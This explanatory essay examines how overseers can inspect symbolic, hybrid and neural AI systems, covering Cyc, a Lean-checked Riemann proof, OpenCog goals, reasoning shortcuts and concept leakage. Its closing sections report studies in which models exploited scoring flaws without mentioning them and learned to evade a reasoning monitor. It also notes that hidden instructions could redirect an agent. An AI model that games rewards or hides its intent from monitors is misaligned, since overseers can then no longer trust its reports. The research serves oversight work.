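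A unit in a trained network usually comes with no hypothesis about what it means, and it may not have a tidy meaning. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that these models do represent the things they model, but that the available evidence doesn't justify a general belief that their units stand for particular features of those things. Researchers therefore have to find out whether a unit has a meaning and, if it does, what that meaning is. Checking a proposed meaning is usually much easier than finding one, so Wentworth's argument understates the value of honest labels.

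That advantage shrinks when a system creates its own terms. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, describes a dilemma about facts such as "tires are usually black". If programmers write all such facts into the source code, they must also handle tyres of other colours, muddy tyres and so on, until the code is so long that it is basically inscrutable. If they don't, a learning algorithm has to discover the facts, and its designers no longer choose what each internal part means.

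The dilemma is serious for anyone who hopes to hand-label a general intelligence, but "inscrutable" can mean either that a system is too large to grasp as a whole or that nobody can find the parts relevant to a question. Reading Cyc's roughly 30 million assertions at ten seconds each would take one person about 40 working years, so nobody can grasp the whole. An overseer with a question about tyres could still search for the relevant statements and read them in an afternoon, whereas no comparable search exists for a trillion unlabelled weights.

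People have nonetheless used Wentworth's essay to dismiss whole families of designs. In *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, a forum discussion from April 2025, the questioner gave HOUDINI as an example, which searches for programs that combine trainable neural functions. One reply was only a link to the essay. Another participant wrote that nobody knew of a neurosymbolic architecture that was meaningfully safer than deep learning. That may be true, but the label argument doesn't establish it. A readable program shows how its neural parts fit together, which helps with tracing even if each part is opaque. But it doesn't show what the parts have learned to respond to, so it can't rule out that a hybrid reaches right answers using the wrong concepts.

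### Five questions for an overseer

An overseer can ask the same five questions of any system, whatever its designers call it:

1. Can a person read what the system has stored? Two people who did not build it could each paraphrase the same random sample of items. If all 300 items in a sample are readable, the overseer can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the whole store is unreadable.
2. Can a person trace the steps to a particular conclusion? The overseer should choose the conclusion afterwards, so that nobody can prepare a trace specially.
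3. Does the trace give the real and complete cause? The overseer can change one of the listed reasons and run the system again, then change something that isn't on the list. Normally only the first change should affect the result.
4. Do the symbols mean in the world what their labels suggest? The best tests are cases where the label and a likely substitute come apart, such as a wet pavement on a dry day or an asthmatic patient who received only ordinary treatment.
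5. Can the person responsible understand enough of the system before they have to act? This calls for a trial with the real display, a realistic problem and a clock.

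## What overseers can inspect in a fully explicit system

An overseer can question Cyc in ways that would not work on a large neural network. Lenat and Marcus put explanation first on their list of abilities that a trustworthy AI needs. They want users to be able to ask "Why is that?" repeatedly and get more basic knowledge each time, until the answers reach first principles or facts that somebody supplied. They note that people rarely hold each other to this standard, except in science and in important decisions such as those about a relative's medical care.

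### Asking why

In one of their examples, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. The knowledge base includes rules that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and that happy people smile. The engine assumes that the person is not smiling, combines this assumption with the rules, and reaches a contradiction within about ten steps.

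Those steps also explain the conclusion. An overseer who asks why the person is smiling learns that the person is happy. Repeating the question leads to the daughter's accomplishment and the parent's love for her, then to the rule that people love their children, and finally to the rule's source. According to Cycorp, every chain of justification ends in a record that a particular source told Cyc something in a particular context at a particular time. A user who disagrees can add knowledge that overrides Cyc's in that context. An overseer can use the record to find out whom to ask about a rule, but still has to check separately whether the rule is true.

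An overseer can also remove a premise and run the question again. Cyc keeps all the arguments it finds for and against an answer, so the answer may stay the same even if one of those arguments used the premise. Without the rule about loving one's children, for example, the engine might still conclude that the person is smiling, perhaps because somebody is filming and people smile for cameras. To find out whether the rule played a part in the original argument, the overseer would have to compare the arguments before and after removing it.

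Searching for every statement that names a person or goal is quick, but it misses general rules that apply without naming that person or goal. In the earlier example of Fred, who lives in Vitoria, a search for "Fred" would miss the rules about Spaniards and residents of Vitoria that determine which language he probably speaks at home.

Lenat and Marcus claim that even long arguments can be trustworthy and interpretable, because the full reasoning is always available and an auditor can check the source of every step. But readers may get little use from an explanation even when it is available, and the best test of this came from a chemistry exam.

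### Project Halo

In the early 2000s, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company Vulcan wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer and explain questions about much of science. It hired teams from Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise and the research institute SRI International for a pilot. *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, a page from UT-Austin's Knowledge Systems Group by members of the SRI team, describes the task as spending four months building a knowledge base that could do well in Advanced Placement chemistry, an American exam that can earn school students university credit. Vulcan privately set the bar high enough that it expected the test to expose the technology's weaknesses.

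The teams encoded 70 pages of a textbook. Vulcan then locked their systems on identical servers and released 100 new questions. Half were multiple choice, and the rest required calculations or short essays. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations neither added nor lost information. Three chemistry professors marked 168 parts, giving each up to one point for the answer and another for the explanation.

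The systems did better than Vulcan expected. Most of the overall marks for correctness were above 40%, equivalent to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale. Human candidates averaged 2.82. SRI scored slightly higher than Ontoprise, which scored slightly higher than Cycorp. The systems did worse on explanations, where none got more than 45% of the marks from any professor, or more than 30% on the essay questions. Part of the gap is to be expected, because a system rarely had a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

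| | Cycorp | Ontoprise | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on multiple choice | Just over 50% | About 70% | About 70% |
| How the system produced its explanations | Automatic translation of the proof | A second round of inference over the proof, mostly filling in handwritten templates | Handwritten templates attached to the rules |
| Time for the exam | Over 12 hours | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Time after later improvements | About 27 hours | 9 minutes | 30 minutes |

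Cycorp's first time is hard to compare with the second, because its server crashed and the rerun continued until the time limit.

Several of the differences had little to do with logic. SRI had four chemists help write its knowledge base, while the other teams had their own engineers learn the chemistry. Cycorp lost marks on multiple choice because its program sometimes returned every option it couldn't disprove, and answers with more than one letter earned nothing. It did slightly better than the others on the detailed questions, where this strategy didn't matter.

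Cyc's explanations were complete and usually correct, but some were more than 16 pages long. The professors complained that the important chemistry was "buried" under trivial steps, such as every line of the arithmetic. One wrote that no question on the exam needed more than half a page of reasoning.

SRI's explanations got the best marks because engineers had decided in advance what to leave out. For each rule, an engineer could write a sentence to introduce it, another to report its result, and a list of the supporting facts that needed their own explanation. To explain the concentration of ions in a sodium hydroxide solution, for instance, the program stated that strong bases are strong electrolytes and that sodium hydroxide is a strong base, then gave the concentration. It omitted the rest of the proof. This suits a student, but an overseer looking for a mistake may need the steps that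 the engineer thought were not worth showing.

Cycorp later worked on the problem, and its 2021 brochure describes a compromise. Cyc selects the few steps most worth telling a particular user, who can then ask for more detail about any of them. The user can still inspect the whole argument this way, but has to suspect the right step to find an error.

All three systems failed badly on an exam question about phenol, a very weak acid. The usual formula gives a pH of about 7.4 for a very dilute solution, which would make it slightly alkaline. The systems had to say whether this value was acceptable and, if not, why. The formula ignores the ions that come from water, which outnumber those from so little acid. A system could follow the formula, show every step correctly, and still have no way to detect that the formula didn't apply.

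The pilot also gives some indirect evidence about how usable Cyc's ontology is. Cycorp's system drew on thousands of existing concepts, and its knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than the other systems', but the team couldn't show that the extra knowledge helped. One suggested reason was that Cycorp's own engineers couldn't use it in the time available. An outside overseer would presumably find it even harder. The pilot didn't test whether a newcomer could find a relevant rule, because the professors only read finished explanations.

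### What the trace leaves out

According to Cycorp, some of Cyc's arguments run to a thousand steps. Reading an argument that long would take nearly three hours at ten seconds a step. Checking a random sample of steps doesn't help much, because one bad step can ruin an argument. An overseer who checks 100 of the 1,000 steps will miss a single bad one nine times in ten.

Cycorp's layered explanations can do much better. Suppose the argument divides into ten parts, each with ten smaller parts of ten steps. An overseer who can recognise a false intermediate conclusion can find the bad step with at most 30 judgments, by opening only the part that went wrong at each level. But this works only when the overseer knows enough to judge the intermediate conclusions, and perhaps nobody does if Cyc is working out how a mutation leads to osteoporosis.

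Even a complete trace omits things that shaped the answer. When one of Cyc's specialised modules solves an equation or looks up a stored connection, the trace shows the result as a step, but an overseer would have to read the program code to check how the module reached it. As with the aluminium bicycle, the trace also doesn't show why the engine found this argument before another. Lenat and Marcus point out that CycL can express what the engine is trying to do at any moment and why, so some of this information could be readable, though Cyc's learned search guidance would be harder to express in a sentence.

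Cyc looks up changeable premises, such as share prices, in third-party databases when it needs them. An investigator who reruns a question a month later may therefore get a different answer from the same rules, unless someone kept the original data. Clients can also put confidential knowledge in separate microtheories, so two applications may reach the same answer by very different proofs. An overseer with access to only one application can't assume that the other works the same way.

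An overseer who reads the knowledge base also learns little about conclusions the engine hasn't drawn yet. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a few steps of reasoning from Cyc's existing statements could produce trillions of trillions of new ones. An overseer can ask about any of them, but has to think of the question first. Two sensible rules, entered by different people in different decades, may together imply something absurd or dangerous that neither person considered.

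### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics avoids some of these difficulties because its terms have exact definitions and its rules have no exceptions. It also now has an explicit argument far longer than any of Cyc's. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, has a real part of ½. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

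The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The communities confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted every step. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 working years just to read the proof. One of the checkers, nanoda, checked all of it in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

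The proof's code would also be unpleasant to read. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained any comments. The final argument needed 6.6% of the proof, and the rest built the mathematical tools for it. Volunteers who tried to delete everything the theorem didn't use found only about 8% to remove, and their trimmed version never compiled.

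On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein, who had already checked the long proof, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the short one also passed every check, including those by six different checkers. At ten seconds a line, someone could read it in about five weeks. Sernau's group also released a second edition for human readers, with clearer structure and extensive documentation, which runs to about 300,000 lines. The chemistry professors had wanted shorter explanations, but a proof can also be too compressed to follow.

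Understanding a proof takes longer than checking or reading it. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and some supporting estimates. It reduces the inequality to 13 further hypotheses but proves none of them outright. The Lean code proves all of this, so the gaps are in the human account, not in the theorem. Another guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into 14 components and marks which ones its compilers had checked separately by machine and which they had only read. The difficult part is again the estimate about prime numbers, while the steps from there to the hypothesis are relatively well understood.

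*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the first reactions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought distilling its ideas would take years. By late November, then, mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true and had a formal reason for every step of the proof, but many could not have explained why it was true.

The code doesn't record how Claude found the proof either. A finished proof leaves out the failed attempts, the guesses and the reasons for trying one idea before another. Sernau's version proves the same theorems with very different code, and nobody could work out from either version what happened during the search. Alpöge has said that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude overtook him near the end. When he wanted a timeline, he had Claude search back through their work and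 reconstruct one.

This matters to an overseer who wants to know about the model, even though a valid proof is valid however someone found it. Thousands of correct proofs wouldn't show what Claude would do if it got stuck, or whether it would look for a bug in the checker instead of a proof. In Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), a developer of Lean recalls that people began to worry about this when AI systems became good at finding such bugs, though he hadn't seen an agent try to exploit one without being asked to.

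### Beliefs and conduct

To predict what a system will do, an overseer needs to know its beliefs, what it is trying to achieve, how it chooses between actions, and which of its beliefs it will use in the time available. For example, a locksmith and a burglar may believe all the same things about locks, so an overseer couldn't identify the burglar from those beliefs alone.

Cyc mostly answers questions, so people usually decide what to do with its conclusions. If engineers used it to control an agent, the agent's goals could be explicit too. Lenat and Marcus want everyone affected by a trustworthy AI to be able to inspect its ethical principles. But they also expect those principles to conflict and have exceptions, for example when a lie would spare someone's feelings. The rule "do not lie" is useful for an overseer to know, but it isn't enough to predict what the agent will tell a patient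 who asks whether a scar looks bad. That also depends on which exceptions the engine finds and how it ranks the arguments.

The engine's answer also depends on the time limit. Cyc allows less time for a question during a conversation than for one that can wait. An auditor who lets the engine run overnight may get a careful answer that it would not reach in the second or two it has with the patient. To learn how the deployed system behaves, the auditor has to test it with the same time limit, hardware and data, just as they would test a neural network.

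### What formal verification can add

Formal verification can prove that a program meets its specification for every input, whereas testing checks only the inputs that somebody tries.

Engineers can verify a small program that checks answers instead of the program that finds them. Claude's search for the Riemann proof was far too complicated to verify, but the proof checkers are much smaller. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided the usual axioms of set theory are sound. Engineers could do the same for Cyc by writing a small, verified program that checks whether every step in a finished argument follows from its premises. An overseer would then no longer have to trust 1,100 modules. The check wouldn't show whether the premises were true, or whether the engine had missed a better argument.

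A similar checker could guard an agent's actions. If it blocked every plan that broke a certain rule, the rule would hold even if nobody understood how the agent came up with its plans. The formal rule would still have to mean what people intended.

This is difficult even in mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting Lean-checked proofs, gives a definition named FermatsLastTheorem. It appears to state that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But in Lean zero is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the definition, and the problem would show up in Lean only when someone tried to prove the statement.

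To trust the Riemann proof, a person has to read about twenty lines that state what it proves. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them clause by clause. One clause excludes the negative even numbers, where the zeta function is zero for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Without it, the statement would be false. Another excludes the number 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns an arbitrary value there. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll recall in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that the first version of the statement lacked this clause until two colleagues noticed. The arbitrary value is about −0.977. If it had been 0, the hypothesis as first written would have been false merely because of the library's choice.

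Twenty lines is unusually short, because experts had already built and checked the definitions underneath. For the classification of finite simple groups, another theorem with a recent machine-checked proof, Xena counts about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. People can also attach a valid proof to the wrong claim. Of about 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem.

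A specification that is too loose is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because the proof succeeds and people become less vigilant. An overly strict specification usually causes a visible failure, since nobody can prove that the system meets it.

Everyday life has no library of expert-checked definitions to build on. Suppose engineers want a robot to keep bicycles dry, and prove that within ten minutes of its rain gauge detecting rain, it will bring in any bicycle standing outdoors. If the gauge freezes, the robot can leave every bicycle out in the sleet without violating the specification. If the gauge works, the robot will take the bicycle of a customer who has stopped in the rain to put on a raincoat.

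## What overseers can inspect in a hybrid system

An overseer can read the statements that a hybrid system's logic uses, but has to find out separately what they refer to and how much of the system's behaviour they explain. If a robot's symbol "Raining" depends on a rain gauge, an engineer can at least test the gauge. In a hybrid system, a neural network often replaces the gauge, and its training determines what the symbol responds to. Other subsymbolic parts determine which statements the logic uses.

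### An OpenCog-style system, part by part

In the earlier example of the apple on a high ledge, attention brought the memory of building steps into focus but not the memory of a ladder, and PLN concluded that steps would probably work. Suppose the agent's records show that steps worked in 3 of 4 attempts and a ladder in 9 of 10. An overseer who checks PLN's derivation will find true premises and a correctly applied formula. The derivation doesn't show that the agent had a better option, because the ladder never became a premise.

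The attention values explain part of this. Each atom's short-term importance is an ordinary number, so the overseer can see that the steps had 30 units, the ladder had 12, and the threshold for the focus was 20. Explaining why the steps had 30 is harder. Suppose they received 6 units from each of five other atoms. If the overseer removes one of the five and runs the system again, the steps still have 24 units and stay in the focus. Testing the atoms one at a time would suggest that none of them mattered, although removing any two would have kept the steps out of the focus. With dozens of atoms passing importance to each other, and links that change with use, there are far too many combinations to test.

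Maps and attractors are harder still, because they have no stated meaning and an overseer has to guess at one.

Engineers could make the derivation more informative by saving the attention values with it. An overseer could then raise the ladder's importance above the threshold and repeat the inference. If the agent now fetches the ladder, the overseer learns that attention, not the evidence about steps, determined the original choice. This test works only if the overseer already suspects the ladder is relevant.

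### Explicit and implicit goals

OpenCog's goals are also partly readable. According to Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, OpenCog represents its explicit goals in uncertain logic, but it also has implicit goals, which are maps of habitual patterns of activity. They recommend giving a system one or more stable "top goals", from which it derives subgoals, and having these goals govern a significant share of what it does.

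Not all of the system's activity has to be goal-directed. OpenCog's designers also wanted spontaneous activity, which can help when the route to a goal is unclear. Goertzel and Pitt suggest checking that such activity isn't predicted to harm the rest of the goal system. That check depends on the system's own predictions, so it would miss any harm the system failed to predict.

Stating a goal explicitly does not guarantee that the system will pursue it, because other processes may sometimes make it act against that goal. People can also be wrong about which goals their own behaviour serves.

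The plan for teaching ethics shows how the two kinds of goal could differ. A human teacher would give the agent feedback on its choices, and the agent's goal system would initially favour the teacher's approval. If the agent learns to share its blocks and the teacher praises it each time, its explicit goal might be "help others" while its habits lead it to do whatever earns praise. The two goals produce the same behaviour as long as the teacher is watching. An overseer couldn't detect the difference by reading the explicit goal, but could test for it by leaving the agent with someone who needs help when there is no prospect of praise.

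Deleting a goal may not remove its influence either. Goertzel and Pitt want to embed each top goal in a network of related concepts, partly to make the goal hard to remove. They point out that if the network describes the goal well enough, it could influence the system much as the goal did. They also expect attention patterns to fade slowly, which may protect ethical habits from harmful replacements. Both features would also make a bad goal harder for an engineer to correct.

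### Wrong concepts that satisfy the logic

A hybrid system can also reach correct answers through valid logic while its neural part has learned the wrong concepts. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The simplest example uses exclusive-or, an operation that gives 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. A network looks at two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and reports what they are. A logical rule then calculates the exclusive-or. During training, the system learns only whether the final answer was right. Suppose the network learns to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

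| Digits in the images | Correct answer | Digits the network reports | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every answer is correct even though every reported digit is wrong. More training examples of the same kind would not help, because the swapped network already gets all four cases right. If the rule added the digits instead, the swap would produce wrong answers, because two zeros add up to 0 and two ones add up to 2.

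*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with higher stakes. A car's neural network detects pedestrians and red lights in camera images, and a rule makes the car stop for either. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the chance that there is at least one reason to stop is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8), or 92%. If the network had swapped the two concepts, the chance would still be 92%. Training on the car's decisions therefore can't distinguish a network that recognises pedestrians from one that labels them as red lights.

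The swap becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with a different rule. An ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road. If its network labels pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive at them. Even before anyone changes the rule, the car's explanations are wrong, since they give a red light as the reason when the car stopped for a person. Formal verification can also miss the swap, because engineers might prove that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is active without proving that the concept is active when a pedestrian is present.

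A network can also take a cruder shortcut than a swap and satisfy a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never reporting P, as *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) explains. For example, a self-driving car whose network never reports a pedestrian will always satisfy the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop". The risk is greatest when logical rules provide most of the training signal and there are few labelled examples.

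### How common shortcuts are, and what removes them

It is possible to look for shortcuts before training a network. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, wrote a program that takes a task's rules and lists every way of assigning concepts to the network's outputs that satisfies them. Any assignment other than the intended one is a shortcut. They then removed shortcuts by adding constraints, each of which fixes the meaning of one output. They tested eight standard tasks:

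| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | Constraints added to remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of digits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits from 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Sums of even and odd digits | 10 | 35 | 2 |
| Other digit arithmetic | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (scenes of objects) | 8 | 10,000 or more | About 7, in 80% of attempts |
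| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | Not removed |

The program stopped counting at 10,000. For the last four tasks, Takemura and colleagues derived the rules from only two to eight artificial examples, so a full training set might rule out many of these shortcuts. The figures are better evidence that shortcuts are possible than that trained networks learn them. Marconato and colleagues cite many studies in which networks did learn shortcuts under standard training conditions, but they say it is difficult to judge how often this happens outside benchmarks.

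The repairs are less impressive for two of the harder tasks, where the rules did so little to fix the outputs' meanings that the researchers had to specify every one. BDD-OIA needed 21 constraints for its 21 outputs, and Kandinsky needed 8 for its 8. An engineer would also have to get those meanings into the network, usually with labelled examples.

The check took about half a second or less on each task, but it can't always be fast. Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task has any shortcuts is as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution, so the time the check takes can grow exponentially, as it can for logical reasoning itself.

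The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves, so that training penalizes a network for calling a pedestrian a red light. This takes a lot of labelling. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a prototype-based method that needs fewer labels. Engineers label a few examples of each concept, and the network classifies new images by their similarity to those examples. Marconato and colleagues report that in theory this can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling, if the examples of each concept form a separate cluster inside the network.

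Engineers can also change the rules. In the driving example, they could add a rule that a light is never red and green at once. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights would then break the rule whenever a pedestrian appeared beside a green light. This wouldn't work for arithmetic, because the rules of addition are fixed.

Another option is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts, though this can still leave some misreadings possible. Suppose a network is trained on a handwritten 4 and 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and 2 with the answer 5. It could get both sums right by reading the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4. Marconato and colleagues suggest also training it on the products, 20 and 6, which would rule out that misreading. But the network could still read the 4 as 5 and the 5 as 4, because addition and multiplication both ignore order, so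 their claim that only the correct reading remains isn't quite right. A third task, determining whether the first digit is larger than the second, would rule out that swap and the matching swap of 3 and 2.

Marconato and colleagues compare ten remedies for shortcuts. Labelling and prototypes each removed all the shortcuts in digit arithmetic and in two sets of artificial scenes. Researchers had tried only four of the ten remedies, including these two, on BDD-OIA, which uses real dashcam images, and none removed all the shortcuts there.

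When labels are scarce, an overseer can at least look for warning signs by training several copies of the system separately. If some copies read a digit as 0 and others read it as 1, yet all give correct answers, the rules don't determine what the digit is. This method takes little human effort, but agreement among the copies doesn't prove that their concepts are right, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

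### Information hidden in a correct concept

A concept can also carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a network estimates the probability that a bicycle is wet, and a later stage uses that number to predict rust. The network outputs 0.93 for wet steel bicycles and 0.91 for wet aluminium ones. Both numbers are accurate, since they mean "almost certainly wet", but the later stage can use the small difference to distinguish steel from aluminium. It will then predict rust correctly, but the explanation will include only the wetness and not the metal.

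PLN attaches a truth value made of two numbers to each statement, and a network that supplies these numbers could encode extra information in them. A number with three decimal places can take about a thousand values, enough to carry roughly ten yes-or-no facts. PLN's fixed formulas wouldn't decode this information, but a learned component that reads the same numbers could.

In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in concept models, which predict a set of named concepts and then use them to work out the answer. The learned concepts encoded information beyond their definitions, which made explanations based on them misleading. The obvious remedies, such as rounding every concept to yes or no, didn't fully work. In the bicycle example, rounding turns both values into "wet" and removes the hidden signal. An overseer can also use rounding as a test, since a sharp fall in accuracy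 suggests that the later stage was using more than the named concepts. The fall could also mean that the system was making legitimate use of uncertainty about the concepts. Rounding can still miss leakage because a combination of several yes-or-no concepts can encode extra information.

### Reading the subsymbolic part directly

An overseer who doubts a concept's name can try to examine the network behind it. One method suits recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves and so can have attractors. An analyst looks for fixed points, the states that the network's update leaves unchanged, and then studies what happens close to each one. A single unit is enough to show the idea. Suppose its next value is tanh(2x), where x is its current value and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The unit has three fixed points:

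| Fixed point | What happens to a small disturbance at each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.957 | It shrinks to about a sixth | The unit returns |
| 0 | It doubles | The unit moves away |
| 0.957 | It shrinks to about a sixth | The unit returns |

The unit can therefore hold one yes-or-no memory. The analysis doesn't show whether the memory is about rain or dogs.

In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak applied this method to trained networks. One network had been trained to store the direction of the latest pulse on each of three input lines. They found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of stored directions, and unstable points between them that guided the network from one combination to another. This explains well how the network worked, but the researchers had chosen the task and knew what the eight states should represent. In OpenCog, an analyst could look for resting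 points in the flow of importance between atoms. But the system keeps adding atoms and changing links, so the results would soon be out of date.

Rule extraction is the attempt to replace a network with readable rules that behave the same way. For the three-weight unit that responds to rain, a program can try all eight inputs and write down the rule. A network with 30 yes-or-no inputs has about a billion cases, so the program has to choose which to try. In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav extracted simple state machines from recurrent networks. They ran each network on particular strings of characters and corrected the state machine whenever its output differed from the network's. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes in training or testing. The extraction revealed strings that this network wrongly accepted, including some without an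 @ sign.

The extracted rules showed what the network did but not how its weights produced that behavior. Rules can also match a network on every tested case and still differ from it on a new one. For a network that takes photographs as input, an accurate set of rules might be too long to read.

Researchers look for features and circuits in language models. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as Texas, and a circuit is a set of features that affect each other. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active as an intermediate step before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that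 the Texas features helped to cause the original answer.

The researchers said their methods gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they traced a simplified replacement for the model, so they could miss part of what the real model did. As of December 2026, researchers can use circuit methods to answer some specific questions about large models, but not to give a complete account of one.

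Hybrid designers could build such findings into the system. In 2023 Goertzel proposed linking atoms to patterns of activity inside a language model. In his example, the model has learned the board game Othello. Some atoms would represent board locations, and others the corresponding combinations of neuron activity. An overseer could then use the Atomspace to see what position the model was representing as it chose a move. The links would need testing like any other label, because a pattern that tracks a square in ordinary games might not do so in an unusual one.

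### What OmegaClaw's proof trail covers

OmegaClaw makes the division between readable and unreadable parts especially clear. *OmegaClaw-Core* promises "auditable proof trails for its reasoning", but it is a language model that directs the formal reasoners. Suppose a user writes, "It hardly ever rains here, so can I leave my steel bicycle out tonight?" The agent might handle this in four stages:

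1. The language model decides to use logic and picks one of the two formal engines.
2. It turns the message into statements, for example that rain tonight has a strength of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.6.
3. The engine derives the chance of rust.
4. The language model reads the result and writes a reply.

The proof trail covers the third stage. It can show exactly how the engine got from 0.1 to its conclusion, but not why "hardly ever" became 0.1 rather than 0.02, or why the model left out the fact that the user lives by the sea. The first stage matters too, because the two engines can give quite different answers from the same information. There is no proof to inspect if the model does not use logic at all, which was usually the case in the observations from *Architectural Comparison* when the choice was left to it.

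Besides the proof, an overseer can inspect the software's logs. According to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, these show the agent's choice of tools and what the guide calls its reasoning process. By default, the prompt includes up to 30,000 characters of recent history, and a memory search returns up to 20 items. An overseer who saves each prompt can therefore see exactly what information the model received, but not how the model used it, which remains hidden in the weights.

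Premises that come from other software can also be misleading. The same guide gives the code for a tool that analyses share prices and labels each indicator "BUY", "SELL" or "HOLD". The code returns "BUY" whenever an indicator's latest value is higher than the one before. One indicator is the relative strength index, and traders often treat a high value as a warning that a share has become too expensive. The tool can therefore return "BUY" just as the index rises into the range that a trader would take as a reason to sell. If the agent stored that label as evidence for buying the share, every later step in the proof could be valid even though the premise was misleading.

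The project's disclaimer lists further problems. The language model's outputs are non-deterministic, so the same message may produce different premises on another day. An overseer can measure this by having the model translate the message 20 times. If the strength of one premise ranges from 0.05 to 0.3, the conclusion is less certain than it appears from any single proof. The agent can also change its skills, memory and operating logic while it runs, so an auditor needs a copy of the code from the moment of the decision. Outsiders may also be able to influence the agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads.

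Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose extending checks to the model's own written arguments. Their method has a language model reason in single steps, in ordinary language, and state the premises, rule and conclusion for each one. A program can then check that each step is valid in a chosen logic, without access to the model's internals. This wouldn't show that the model reached its conclusion by those steps, since the model could settle on an answer first and then write a valid argument for it.

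### Whether written reasoning reflects the process

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to read than activity in the network, but researchers have found that it often leaves out important causes of the answer. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

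The researchers also trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned rewards. The models learned to exploit it in more than 99% of cases. In most of the settings, though, they mentioned the flaw in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time, so an overseer relying on that reasoning would usually have missed the exploitation.

Lindsey's group found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it did a simple addition did not match its actual computation. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, its reply described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

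Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring. In another 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a second model could catch cheating on programming tasks much more reliably by reading the first model's reasoning than by looking only at its actions. But when they trained the first model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, it eventually learned to cheat without writing down its intention. Developers who want to use written reasoning as evidence therefore have to be careful about how they train the model.

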